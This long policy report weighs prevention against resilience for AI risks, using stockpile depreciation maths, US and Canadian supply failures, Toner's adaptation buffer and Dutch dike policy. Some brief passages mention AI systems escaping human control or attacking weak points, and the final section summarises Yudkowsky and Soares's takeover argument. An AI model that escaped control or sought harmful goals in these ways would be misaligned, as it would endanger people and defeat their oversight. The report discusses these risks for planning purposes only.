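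Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, adapted the framework to companies that supply AI agents. They chose 16 indicators, such as whether a company can halt its agents quickly, and searched 21 public Microsoft documents for evidence of each. Microsoft did best where resilience fitted its products, for example in security software and checking agents' identities. It did worse where a firm commitment might conflict with its commercial interests, including on binding limits on risk, duties to shut agents down in an emergency, compensation or repair for people whom agents harm, and public reporting of incidents.

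The search also showed that counting mentions can be misleading. Risk limits and the repair of errors were among the four topics with the most matching passages, yet Simons and colleagues found the commitments on them weak. Their method covers only what a company publishes, so it can't distinguish an undisclosed safeguard from a missing one or determine whether a disclosed safeguard works. They studied one company and haven't yet tested whether different readers would classify the passages the same way.

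Evidence on effectiveness is even thinner. Bengio and colleagues judge current efforts uneven and largely untested, and the measures in their table of examples come from experience with hazards that didn't involve AI. Stockpiles and quarantines, for instance, have a long record against natural disease, but nobody knows how well they would work against a pathogen that someone designed with AI to evade them.

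Simons and colleagues suggest using databases of AI incidents to check whether companies that score well on their indicators have fewer or less severe failures. That would help with frequent, minor failures, but a national shutdown or a loss of control is too rare to supply the data, so planners would have to rely on exercises and comparisons with other disasters. For now, anyone calculating what a lasting defence is worth has to guess one of the most important inputs, the share of the loss that the defence would prevent.

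## How fast do resilience measures wear out, and what does upkeep take?

A defence that works when a government buys it may not work ten years later. The most familiar reason is decay, as when masks expire, untested generators fail to start, or trained staff leave. A defence can also become obsolete while still intact, because the threat has changed. A filter that catches the fraudulent emails today's AI models write could work as designed for years while missing more and more of those from newer models.

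Decay is fairly predictable, and money can usually reverse it, since a new mask works as well as the old one once did. Obsolescence depends on how quickly AI improves, and someone may have to invent a replacement before anyone can buy it.

### What it costs to keep a defence at full strength

If a defence costs K to build and loses a share δ of its value every year, keeping it at full strength costs δK a year. A hospital group that owns 100 generators and loses two a year has to buy two a year for as long as it wants to have 100.

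Suppose the hospital backup system from the earlier example costs $100m and again saves an average of $10m a year when new, and the discount rate is 3%. If the system depreciates at 2% a year, upkeep costs $2m a year and leaves a net saving of $8m a year. If the danger never ends, those net savings are worth $267m today, or $167m after subtracting the purchase price. If the government instead lets the system decay, the savings are worth $200m today, or $100m after subtracting the purchase price.

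At a depreciation rate of 30%, the government would have to spend $30m a year to protect a saving of $10m, so upkeep isn't worth paying for. Buying the system was a mistake too, because it saves only about $30m before it wears out.

| Depreciation rate | Upkeep a year | Net value with upkeep | Net value if left to decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2m | $167m | $100m |
| 5% | $5m | $67m | $25m |
| 7% | $7m | zero | zero |
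| 10% | $10m | −$100m | −$23m |
| 30% | $30m | −$767m | −$70m |

Both columns reach zero at 7% because renewal at an unchanged price earns the same return as the original purchase. Upkeep is worthwhile if the yearly saving exceeds (r + δ) × K, where r is the discount rate, δ is the yearly depreciation rate and K is the cost of the measure. A cheaper defence can wear out faster and still be worth maintaining. At 30% depreciation, a system that saved $10m a year would be worth maintaining if it cost less than about $30m.

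A dollar of upkeep on the slow-wearing system pays for itself only if the danger lasts at least 14 more years. A government that expected attacks on hospitals to stop in ten years would therefore be right to let the system run down, although this would look the same as neglect to outsiders.

Failures can also use up a defence. A hospital can reuse its backup system after every attack, but it can use a vaccine dose only once. If each failure consumes a share u of the stock, average upkeep rises to (δ + h × u) × K a year, where h is the hazard rate. At a hazard rate of 5%, a stockpile emptied by every attack would cost $7m a year to maintain instead of $2m, and its net value would drop from $167m to zero. Repeated failures therefore strengthen the case for reusable defences over consumable ones.

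### Masks and ventilators in the United States

The United States keeps emergency medical supplies in its Strategic National Stockpile. During the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, officials sent out 85 million N95 respirators, fitted masks that block most airborne particles, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. (CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year* gives a count of more than 98 million.) Manufacturers urged the government to restock at once, and an association of state health officials recommended the same in 2010.

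The government never substantially replenished its masks. When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile held about 12 million usable N95s, 5 million expired ones and 30 million surgical masks. The roughly 42 million usable masks were about 1% of the 3.5 billion the country would need in a severe pandemic.

Restocking would have been cheap. The New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020) reports that N95s sold for about 85 cents before the pandemic. At that price, 85 million of them would have cost about $72m, roughly an eighth of the stockpile's annual budget of about $600m. If masks last five years in storage, upkeep would then have cost about $14m a year plus warehouse space.

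Officials spent the money on drugs and equipment for other emergencies. According to GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, the health department committed nearly $5bn of its ordinary funding from 2015 to 2021 to stockpile purchases, mostly to counter anthrax and smallpox. The stockpile had most of the recommended types of supplies but often not enough of them, which officials blamed on their budget.

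The $600m budget looks inadequate for a stockpile worth about $7bn. Even if officials had spent all of it on replacements, they could have replaced only 8.6% of the stock each year, so the stockpile would shrink unless the average item lasted about 12 years or more.

Officials were relying on private suppliers to fill gaps in an emergency. Fortune (2020) found that the health department placed its first bulk order for N95s on 12 March 2020 and that large deliveries would not arrive until the end of April, later than the White House expected the pandemic to peak. Buying supplies during a disaster can work when one city is short of masks, but in 2020 every country wanted them at once.

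The ventilators, machines that help patients breathe, had a different problem, a gap in maintenance. One company's contract to maintain some of them expired in late August 2019. The government chose another firm for a broader $38m contract, but the first company protested, and the new firm didn't start until late January 2020. At the beginning of April, 2,109 ventilators were unavailable, according to The New York Times, and California received 170 that didn't work.

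It isn't clear how many of these faults began during the lapse. A manufacturer's executive said the machines his company heard about weren't fundamentally broken but probably hadn't had maintenance. Some had flat batteries or missing hoses. A routine check would have found these small faults, but they can make an expensive machine useless to a hospital that needs it the same day.

The government has since tightened its maintenance. A contractor now services every stockpiled ventilator once a year, according to *SNS held Ventilator Maintenance*, a page from ASPR, the federal office that runs the stockpile. The manufacturer recommends servicing every two years.

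HSToday reports that the health department committed $6.1bn of Congress's COVID-19 relief funds to the stockpile, mostly for ventilators and protective equipment. If just a tenth of that stock needed replacing each year, upkeep would cost $610m, about as much as the stockpile's annual budget before the pandemic. Emergency funding also paid for the masks that officials sent out in 2009, and nobody provided regular funding to replace them.

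### Canada's expired surplus

Canada has had trouble with stockpiling both too few pandemic supplies and too many. Before COVID-19, its public health agency threw away 8.8 million masks to save about C$900,000 a year on storage, according to Western Standard's *Ottawa still paying millions to store expired pandemic supplies as stockpile shrinks*. The agency had also ignored a 2011 evaluation that recommended larger reserves. An agency executive told a parliamentary committee that budget cuts were not the reason.

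During the pandemic, Canada's Public Health Agency bought more than four billion items, many of which are now expiring at the same time. Canada's Auditor General reported in October 2026 that the agency had written off C$331m of expired or damaged supplies. CityNews' *Ottawa says it lost $2M from emergency drug stockpile after freezer malfunction* (2026) gives the same figure. Further details come from the audit as quoted in *Public Health Agency wrote off $331 million in supplies* (2026) by Rebel News, a partisan outlet. The agency wrote off these supplies in a single year, and they equalled about a quarter of the stockpile's opening value of C$1.27bn. It distributed supplies worth C$27m in the same year.

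The agency held 162.5 million N95s against its own target of 6 million, so most of what expired was surplus. It had also bought much of the stock at about the same time. The simple formula assumes that masks lose a little protection each year, but they remain usable until a certain date, when the whole batch expires. These losses therefore don't show that medical stockpiles depreciate at 25% a year.

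Staggered buying avoids this. Suppose a country wants 10 million masks that each last five years. If it replaces two million every year, it keeps a full stock and has a predictable bill. If it buys all 10 million at once, it pays nothing for the next four years and then must pay the full amount again. By then, the officials who remember why the country wanted the masks may have left.

A stock of sensible size can also be renewed cheaply if hospitals use the oldest masks in their daily work and the agency replaces them, because the hospitals would have bought masks anyway. This can't work for a stock 27 times the target size or for a smallpox drug that no hospital normally uses. An audit that the Government of Canada (2026) published in May found that more than 95% of the country's doses of avian flu vaccine were unused when they expired in February, and that the agency had not yet decided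 whether it needed to update its supply.

A stockpile can have a high total value and still have large gaps. The Canadian agency held 27 times as many N95s as it wanted, but only 1,200 face shields against a target of one million. A freezer failure in December 2024 destroyed C$20m of medicine. The Auditor General found that the agency had known since 2022 and 2023 about problems with its freezers, including a lack of preventive maintenance, and hadn't fixed them. Another freezer failure later cost C$2m.

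CityNews adds that Canada created the stockpile during the Cold War to prepare for a nuclear emergency, and later adapted it for outbreaks, hurricanes, floods and bioterrorism. General supplies kept some of their value when the government's main worry changed, which is a reason to buy them when nobody knows how long a particular danger will last.

### Why governments let upkeep lapse

Cancelling upkeep saves money immediately, but any harm comes later, if at all. In the hospital example, an official who stops maintaining the slow-wearing system saves $2m a year. At a hazard rate of 5%, there is an 82% chance that no attack will happen during the official's four-year term.

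Voters may make this temptation stronger. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared how US counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with how much federal disaster money they had received. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. (Most of this preparedness counts as resilience in the broad sense.)

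Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, which works out at roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparedness had no significant effect on the vote. Voters rewarded only relief paid to individuals, not shared benefits such as clearing debris.

From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05bn a year on disaster relief and $195m on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimate that another dollar of preparedness spending would have prevented about $7.37 of damage over one four-year election cycle. Comparing counties over time, they found that a 1% increase in preparedness spending, or $6.7m, was associated with about $49.4m less damage in the next cycle.

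Healy and Malhotra put the total benefit at about $15 per dollar, counting all later cycles. This assumes an interest rate of 4% and a depreciation rate of 6%, which they took from research on physical capital in American manufacturing. With the same method, the benefit would be about $43 if the defences never wore out and about $3 if they wore out at 30% a year. They also caution that $15 is an average for projects that governments chose to fund, and that the best unfunded project would probably return somewhat less.

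They didn't separate upkeep from new projects, but upkeep seems even less likely to win votes. A minister can open a new flood barrier or pose beside a shipment of ventilators, but renewing a service contract offers no such publicity, and its benefit is that nothing goes wrong.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about preventing disasters. In large national surveys, most Americans supported more spending on disaster prevention and preparation, even when it meant higher taxes or less relief, and said they would reward candidates for it. People may not vote the way they answer surveys, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures to pay for such work passed as often as other measures did.

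The two studies may both be right. Gilens and colleagues suggest that people hear about relief because it follows a newsworthy disaster, and seldom hear about preparation. They also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. If low visibility is the main problem, governments could publicize upkeep. For example, a health ministry could report each year how many hospitals had restored their records from backups in a test, so that voters could see a lapse before an attack exposed it.

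### The adaptation buffer

Regular maintenance can't fully solve obsolescence, because defenders also need time to respond to each new threat. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time the adaptation buffer, the period between when a dangerous AI capability first appears in the most advanced models and when it becomes widely available.

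The buffer exists because a given level of AI performance becomes cheaper over time, as it did with GPT-3. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, so a government can hope to track the few companies able to pay it. But helping an amateur attack a power grid requires a fixed level of performance, which more and more people can eventually obtain. Toner concludes that trying to permanently stop that ability from spreading would require ever more invasive surveillance and would still fail.

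She proposes using the buffer to prepare, for example by teaching power and water companies about the attacks they will soon face, planning for recovery from major cyberattacks, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as rough ideas, since she isn't a specialist in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

Companies can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for longer, which delays when everybody has the capability. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting a capability before it becomes widespread, for instance by testing how much a model helps people with the steps of making a weapon. This gives defenders an earlier start.

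The buffer is currently short. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that models whose weights anyone can download trail the best private ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. Their estimates come from common benchmark tests, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill could fall outside that range. The buffer can also be shorter for people who get around a private model's safeguards, because they don't have to wait for a downloadable one. But criminals need time to learn to use a new tool, and many downloadable models are too large for a home computer. Toner wrote that a capability often takes a couple of years to get from a world-class computing cluster to a high-end gaming chip.

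A backup system that takes three years to build can't be ready in time if work starts only when the AI capability it guards against appears. With a buffer of 3 to 12 months, hospitals would face the new threat without the backup for two years or more. At an annual hazard rate of 5%, the chance of an attack in that gap is between 10% and 13%. Governments have to begin slow projects before anyone knows exactly which capability will arrive, which favours defences that work against many threats.

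The buffer also limits how much upkeep can achieve. Suppose a new method of attack spreads once a year, and defenders need nine months to update their software each time. A 12-month buffer lets them finish before attackers have the method, but a three-month buffer leaves them exposed for half of every year, so a defence that would otherwise save $10m a year saves only about $5m. Spending more on upkeep helps only if it makes the updates faster.

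Prevention and resilience support each other here. A company that delays publishing a model's weights gives hospitals longer to prepare, although it doesn't remove the danger. The delay is worth much more if the hospitals use the extra time.

Some people hope that defenders can avoid the problem by using the newest AI against attackers who have older models. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, and she wants defensive software that improves as frontier models do. Such software still takes preparation. A hospital, for example, has to install it and have staff who can act on its warnings.

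She doesn't think society's chances are good if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. She also warns that a new technique could make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer. Her argument covers only misuse by people. She is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control, because humanity has no experience with machines more capable than itself.

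### Which defences last

Defences that rely on physical limits or general human skills should wear out more slowly than those that recognise particular threats. The comparison below is a judgement based on how each defence works, not on measured rates of wear.

| Defence | Physical wear | Effect of better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Air filtration | Filters clog and fans break | Small, because filters trap airborne particles whatever germ they carry |
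| Offline backups | Copies go out of date, and storage can fail | Small, as long as attackers can't reach or corrupt the copies |
| Manual fallback | Staff leave or forget the procedure | Small, because the skill doesn't depend on software |
| Content detectors | Almost none | Large, because newer models produce different text, images and sound |
| Software patches | Almost none | Large, because attackers can find other flaws faster |
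| Screening software | Almost none | Large, because people can design things that the software doesn't recognise |

The defences that age slowly still need regular spending. If an attack wiped a hospital's records and the last copy was a month old, the hospital would lose a month of test results and prescriptions. If a fifth of the staff who can run a ward on paper leave each year and nobody trains their successors, about half are left after three years. An untested backup may also contain the attackers' software if they entered the network before the hospital made the copy. But this upkeep is familiar work, and hospitals can plan and pay for it years ahead.

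A patch is unusual among resilience measures because it keeps fixing the flaw it was written for indefinitely. It still protects less over time as other flaws are found, and AI has sped up their discovery.

Screening tools have also needed updating as AI design tools improved. They can still be worth buying, since they can be cheap and can stop people who use older methods. But the budget has to include people who keep improving them and a way to get each update quickly to everyone who does the screening.

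A content detector that lost half its value every year would be worth buying against the $10m-a-year threat only if it cost less than about $14m. It would deliver 97% of its lifetime benefit within five years, so its value would hardly depend on how much longer the danger lasted.

Some medicines should also stay useful longer than others. A vaccine for one strain of flu can become outdated when the virus changes. The universal flu vaccine and the antiviral drugs for many viruses on Toner's list would probably become outdated more slowly, although each dose would still expire.

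Prevention measures vary just as much in how long they last. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say that the safeguard currently hardest to remove from a downloadable model is filtering its training data so that it never learns dangerous material. This could protect people until another company releases an equally capable model without the filtering.

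## What does Dutch flood policy show about living with a permanent hazard?

The Netherlands has defended itself against water for more than a thousand years and can't expect to finish, because rivers will keep running through it and storms will keep driving the sea against it. When Eijgenraam (2009) studied how high Dutch dikes should be, about 11 million people, two-thirds of the population, lived in areas vulnerable to serious flooding. If a permanent danger shifts money from prevention to resilience, that shift should be visible in Dutch budgets.

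The earliest inhabitants relied on resilience, building artificial mounds to escape the floods. Around the year 1000 people began to build dikes, and in the 13th century they set up the first water authority, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Beyond the dyke* (2024). Since then the country has relied mainly on keeping the water out.

### The 1953 flood and the Delta Works

On 1 February 1953 a storm broke the dikes in the south-west Netherlands in 67 places. David van Dantzig's *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956) reports more than 1,800 deaths, over 150,000 hectares flooded, and about 9,000 buildings destroyed and 38,000 damaged. The economic loss was between 1.5bn and 2bn guilders.

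The country recovered quickly. Workers closed the breaches before the next winter, then drained the land and began other repairs. Even so, the government put its effort into prevention. On the advice of a committee of engineers, the Delta Commission, it began the Delta Works, a system of dams, locks and barriers. The commission wanted to close four of the six sea inlets completely. The other two had to stay open because they led to the ports of Rotterdam and Antwerp, so they needed higher dikes.

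### How high should a dike be?

Before 1953, engineers had strengthened dikes mainly from practical experience, according to TU Delft's *Economic Optimization Example*. That approach gives no guidance about floods worse than any on record. In 1939 the engineer Wemelsfelder plotted 50 years of high tides at Hook of Holland and found that the chance of the sea exceeding a given height fell by a constant proportion with every extra metre. The chance never reached zero at any realistic height, so no dike could be completely safe. The government therefore had to decide how high to build them.

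The commission's advisers asked van Dantzig to work out the best height. He compared two costs, building the dike and paying for the floods that would still get over it:

1. Raising the dike by X metres costs k for each metre, plus a fixed sum for starting work.
2. The chance of a flood in any year is p at the present height, and p × e^(−aX) after the dike has been raised, where a measures how quickly the chance falls.
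3. A flood destroys everything behind the dike, worth V, so the average loss is p × e^(−aX) × V a year.
4. The loss recurs every year without end. At a discount rate d, a fund of p × e^(−aX) × V / d today would cover all of it on average.
5. The best X makes the building cost and the fund together as small as possible.

At that point, the last centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as it saves, which gives

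X = (1/a) × ln(p × V × a / (d × k))

The table uses his cautious estimates in this simple version. The chance of a flood is 0.38% a year at a dike height of 4.25 metres, and each extra metre divides it by about 13. The property is worth 10bn guilders, and raising the dike by a metre costs 42m. The discount rate is 2% a year, which is the interest rate minus the growth rate of the wealth behind the dike.

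| Dike raised by | Building cost | Flood losses still to come | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,900m | 1,900m |
| 1 metre | 42m | 141m | 183m |
| 1.83 metres | 77m | 16m | 93m |
| 3 metres | 126m | 1m | 127m |

These totals leave out the fixed cost of starting work. The best choice is to raise the dike by 1.83 metres, to about 6.1 metres, at which height the area would flood about once in 31,000 years. Raising it by a third metre would cost 42m guilders and save about 10m.

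Van Dantzig's full version also allowed for sinking land, rising seas and settling dikes, which he guessed would together lower the dikes by 0.7 metres a century relative to the sea. If nobody restored the height, the chance of a flood would grow by about 1.8% a year, so he included the cost of raising the dikes periodically. He also multiplied the value of the property to account for human lives and the chaos of a flood, and said that officials rather than scientists should choose the multiplier. Doubling the value adds only 27 centimetres to the calculated height. With the most pessimistic estimates and the value doubled, he got 6.73 metres, but he judged that about six metres would be safe enough.

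### What permanence does in this calculation

With the same figures, the best increase in dike height would be 0.93 metres if the danger of flooding lasted five years, 1.41 metres if it lasted 20 years, and 1.83 metres if it never ended. The best spending on prevention is therefore 77m guilders for a permanent danger, about twice the 39m for a five-year one.

A longer danger does not make resilience worth more. At the best dike height, the flood losses still to come are k/a, or about 16m guilders, however long the danger lasts, because a longer danger justifies a dike just high enough to offset the extra years. A measure that made every flood a fifth less damaging would be worth about 4m guilders in all three cases.

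This result requires that each metre of dike costs the same and reduces the chance of flooding by the same proportion. A higher dike needs a wider base, but Van Dantzig found that the cost was very nearly proportional to height over the range he needed. If each further metre had cost much more than the last, the planner would have chosen a lower dike, the remaining losses would have grown with the length of the danger, and resilience would have become more valuable. So the common claim can be right, but only when prevention becomes more expensive as society does more of it.

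Later economists corrected van Dantzig's treatment of economic growth. His solution kept returning the dikes to the same flood probability, which Eijgenraam, in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, calls "both incomplete and wrong". In a growing economy the quantity to control is the expected yearly loss, which Eijgenraam, in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, says should under some conditions stay within a constant range. If the wealth behind a dike grows by 2% a year, it doubles about every 35 years, so the dike has to be strengthened enough to halve the chance of a flood over the same period to keep the expected loss steady.

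### Making room for the rivers

High water on the Rhine and Meuse almost caused floods in 1993 and again in 1995, when the authorities evacuated about 250,000 people as a precaution. In response, the government reinforced the river dikes and started a programme called Room for the River, which cost about €2.3bn. Engineers moved dikes back, lowered floodplains and dug extra channels at more than 30 sites. The Rhine can now carry about 16,000 cubic metres a second where it enters the country, up from 15,000.

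Room for the River is prevention, both by the definitions used here and by the government's own, because a wider river puts less pressure on the dikes and so makes a flood less likely. Admirers often present it instead as a change from fighting water to living with it.

### Three layers of safety

In 2009 the Dutch government adopted "multi-layer safety", a policy that includes resilience. The policy has three layers, and the Court of Audit checked how often each appeared in 25 of the 64 dike projects under way in 2022.

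| Layer | Examples | What the 25 projects did |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Stronger dikes, dunes, wider rivers | All strengthened dikes, and about 30% added minor work on the river |
| Spatial planning | Overflow areas, raised houses, fuse boxes on the top floor | Seven considered it, one adopted it |
| Emergency management | Evacuation routes, shelters, emergency kits | Two considered it, none adopted it |

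The second layer is resilience, and the third mixes response with resilience. Neither originally included rebuilding afterwards.

Several studies suggest that the projects' managers were right to prefer dikes. *Multi-layer safety in the Wadden Sea*, a study of the northern coast and islands, found that second-layer measures aren't cost-effective over large areas, because improving the dikes is almost always cheaper, but that they might be cost-effective in areas outside the dikes. When the Court criticised the infrastructure minister's policy, he replied that many studies had found dikes considerably more cost-effective than the other layers against flooding from the sea and the main rivers.

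One reason to favor dikes is that a dike protects everything behind it for a single price, while each house has to be altered separately. Another is that good dikes reduce the benefit of other protections, such as better building rules. Suppose a flood would cause €10bn of damage, and better building rules would cut that by a fifth. At a discount rate of 2%, the rules are worth €1bn if the area floods once a century on average, but only €10m if it floods once in 10,000 years.

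The evidence is mixed. *A comprehensive assessment of multilayered safety (meerlaagsveiligheid) in flood risk management*, a thesis that modelled the city of Dordrecht, found that in theory the three layers are an alternative to prevention alone. *Adaptation measures and pathways for flood risk in Dordrecht* describes the city's later strategy, which puts more weight on planning and evacuation and also strengthens particular stretches of dike where that is most cost-efficient.

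### How much protection pays

More prevention isn't always worthwhile either. In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making the legal standards at least ten times stricter, to account for growth in the population and economy since 1953. Improving the dikes to match would have cost an estimated €11.5bn. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Eijgenraam et al., 2014) compared costs and benefits across the country and found that stricter standards were efficient in only three critical regions. Kind (2014) reports that an earlier study had concluded that the standards along the Rhine and Meuse were efficient on average, though it recommended more research.

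Parliament changed the law in 2017. The new standards cover every way a dike can fail, including water seeping through it, whereas van Dantzig had considered only water coming over the top. They also depend on what lies behind each stretch of dike. By 2050, nobody living behind the main defences should face more than a one in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. If a flood would kill 1% of the people in an area, its dike may fail at most once in 1,000 years on average. The standard is stricter where extra strength would save more than it cost, which was the case for about 65% of the stretches.

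Resilience can in principle substitute for stronger dikes. If better evacuation meant that a flood killed only 0.5% of the people, a dike that failed once in 500 years would meet the same target. But the law sorts dikes into six classes, each about three times as strict as the one below, so measures behind a dike would have to cut the harm from a flood by about two-thirds to justify moving it down one class. The Court found that few managers could prove a reduction that large, because the minister had no standard figures for what the other layers achieve.

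### Did prevention keep the money?

*Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands*, from a textbook on flood defences, notes that Dutch policy and spending remained focused on prevention because it appeared most cost-effective. The province of South Holland estimates that the Delta Fund, which pays for national water projects, needs €40bn up to 2050, according to Omroep Archipel's *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro voor waterveiligheid*. One dike reinforcement programme accounts for between €14bn and €23bn of that, excluding dunes and the upkeep of storm barriers. The rest isn't all for flood resilience, because the fund also pays for fresh water.

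The Netherlands has centuries of experience with a permanent, survivable hazard, and it has spent most of its flood protection money on prevention. This counts against the simple claim that lasting danger favours resilience. It fits the narrower rule that lasting danger favours defences that wear out slowly, since a dike that loses under 2% of its protection a year is one of the most durable defences a government can buy.

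The split isn't entirely the result of careful comparison, however. The Court points out that the analysis behind the 2017 standards compared flood losses with the cost of stronger dikes, and left out wider rivers, building rules and evacuation. The analysis also assessed projects by what they would achieve by 2050, which disadvantages measures whose benefits come later. Dike managers had a legal duty, a fund and the engineering knowledge to strengthen dikes. For the other layers, they had to persuade provinces, towns and emergency services, and had no clear source of money.

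A manager on one dike project thought teaching residents about the flood risk would be worthwhile. It would have cost about 1% as much as strengthening the dike, but neither the flood-safety budget nor the emergency services would cover it. In another region, emergency planners first heard about a dike project when a contractor asked them about safe routes to the site. North Sea Region, a European cooperation programme, describes similar neglect of planning, emergency management and recovery, and argues that the Netherlands needs a "Plan B" even if its dikes are robust.

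So the Dutch record is good evidence that prevention deserved the largest share, and much weaker evidence that resilience deserved so little.

### Why a safer dike can mean a bigger flood

A strong dike makes the land behind it more attractive, so people build homes, factories and roads there. If the dike then fails, the flood does more damage than it would have before. Geographers call this the levee effect.

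Suppose a new dike cuts the chance of a flood from one in 100 a year to one in 1,000, and the value of the property behind it then grows from €1bn to €5bn. The expected loss falls from €10m a year to €5m. Without the new development, it would have fallen to €1m. The dike is still useful, but the development cancels almost half of its benefit, and any flood now costs five times as much.

Dutch evidence fits this pattern. The Court reports that there are now more people and businesses behind the dikes. Provinces and a minister have approved many new homes in the low-lying west, and the government prefers to put two nuclear power stations at Borsele, which is exposed to the rising sea. Many residents trust the dikes without knowing whether they live in a high-risk area, and are badly prepared for a flood. They also tend to oppose changes behind the dike because they already feel safe.

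None of this shows how much of the growth the dikes caused. The Dutch population and economy have grown since 1953 for many reasons, and the west has the largest cities and ports. Measuring the dikes' effect would require comparing similar places with and without new dikes. But the law clearly does little to slow growth. The 2017 classes are so broad that a million new homes can be built without changing them, and building can continue in the areas that look safest.

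Other governments restrict building. Flanders has identified 235 undeveloped areas where officials must assess the effect on the water system before anyone builds, even if earlier plans allowed houses. In the United States, the national flood insurance programme in principle charges more where the risk is higher, and towns must ban building in the most dangerous areas to join. These rules are a form of resilience that matters more as prevention improves, because they stop the potential damage from growing during the years without a flood.

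### Limburg in 2021 and the change of course

In July 2021 extreme rain fell on Germany, Belgium and the southern Dutch province of Limburg. The floods killed 220 people in Germany and Belgium. The Dutch dikes along the Meuse only just held, but its tributaries overflowed and flooded towns and villages.

Prevention thus narrowly worked where the government had spent most on it, and the damage came where protection was weaker. This matches the two-flood calculation above, where resilience is worth a hundred times more in a place that floods a hundred times as often. The minister accepted that planning measures can be particularly effective on regional and local rivers. He also accepted a task force's advice to add public awareness of floods and recovery after them as two more layers. But the same rain over the low-lying, crowded land around Utrecht or in South Holland would probably have done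 far more damage, so the lesson of Limburg applies beyond small rivers.

Flood prevention may now be starting to cost the Netherlands more. If the sea rose by two metres, stronger dikes might still be feasible, but they would be so high and wide that there would hardly be space for them. In September 2026 Co Verdaas, the commissioner who oversees the national Delta Programme, told the government that engineering alone would not be enough. He wants spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate-proofing to rise from about 1% of GDP, just over €11bn a year, to at least 2%, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). Dikes cannot stop cloudbursts, so households should expect flooded cellars more often, and hospitals and power installations need extra protection.

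His advice also includes a lot of prevention. It calls for about €2bn of new pumps at IJmuiden, which would protect some four million people, and for starting to replace the storm barrier near Rotterdam. Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026) adds that some areas will have to accept salt water in the soil and farm differently.

The motto of the new Delta Programme, "Van maakbaar naar weerbaar", means roughly "from engineered to resilient". Its plans (Deltaprogramma, 2026) nevertheless continue dike reinforcement nationwide, while governments have yet to agree on regular funding for adapting towns and land. The province of Groningen complained that the 2027 budget focuses on flood safety but gives less money to climate adaptation in the longer term (Westerwolde Actueel, *Reactie provincie Groningen op de Miljoenennota 2027*, 2026).

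### What carries over to AI

The Dutch choice was easier because floods differ from AI failures. Van Dantzig had 50 years of tide measurements, and even those left much doubt. The first estimate was that the chance of a flood halves with every 21 centimetres of height, but a study of the most dangerous type of storm raised this to 25 centimetres. Two metres of extra height would make a flood about 740 times less likely by the first estimate, but only 256 times by the second. Nobody has a comparable record for serious AI failures, and the systems change every few months, so a similar calculation would rest almost entirely on guesses.

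Storms also don't react to defences. The law can allow a weaker dike in front of pasture than in front of a city because storms don't target the weaker dike as a way to reach the city. A hacker or a hostile AI system might target the weak point, for example by entering a hospital network through a poorly protected supplier. There is also no reason to expect each extra million spent on AI safety to cut the danger by a fixed proportion, as each extra metre of dike height does.

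The biggest difference between Dutch floods and the worst AI outcomes is what remains afterwards. In 1953 the rest of the country could send engineers, food and money to the south-west. Van Dantzig warned that his method breaks down for a flood so large that the survivors can't reclaim the land, because the loss then jumps and "the whole national existence becomes impossible". He could estimate neither the chance of such a flood nor its cost, so he left it to the officials' judgement. Extinction and permanent loss of control over AI fall entirely within the range his method couldn't handle, so the Dutch experience with survivable floods gives little help.

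Another difference weakens the case for copying the Dutch split between prevention and resilience. A dike protects a country's coast whatever other countries do, but no government acting alone can protect itself from AI in the same way, because a company in another country may release a dangerous model. If this makes preventing some AI misuse expensive and unreliable, resilience could deserve a much larger share of spending against that misuse than it has received against floods.

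Despite these differences, the point about permanence still applies to AI, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to water. A planner should ask how much the next halving of the danger would cost, and whether that cost is rising, before asking how many years the danger will last.

Eijgenraam's correction also applies to AI. If hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on AI twice as much every two years, and the damage from a failure grows in proportion, the chance of failure has to halve every two years just to keep the expected loss constant. The levee effect may speed up this growth in reliance, since people depend more on systems that seem safe. Rules that keep some services able to run without AI would serve the same purpose as limits on building behind a dike, and they would be much cheaper to adopt before those services depend on AI.

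The Dutch made resilience part of national flood policy in 2009 but then did very little of it, mostly because no one had a duty to provide it or a budget for it. Dikes, by contrast, had a legal standard, a deadline, a fund and a named manager for every stretch. A government that wants hospitals to survive AI-assisted attacks would need to set a legal standard and a deadline for their backups and practised repairs, fund them, and name someone responsible for them.

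## Who puts prevention first, who puts resilience first, and how long do they expect danger to last?

People who argue over whether to put prevention or resilience first against AI risk often have different failures in mind. Few of them say how long they expect the danger to last, so readers usually have to infer it from the spending each person favors.

### A first failure that is also the last

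Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rely entirely on prevention. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. *More Was Possible*, a review of the book in Asterisk, explains the reasoning. Developers would try to give the system good goals, but those goals would change beyond recognition as it rapidly improved itself. Keeping people alive would probably not be the most efficient way to achieve whatever goals it ended up with, so the only hope would be not to build it.

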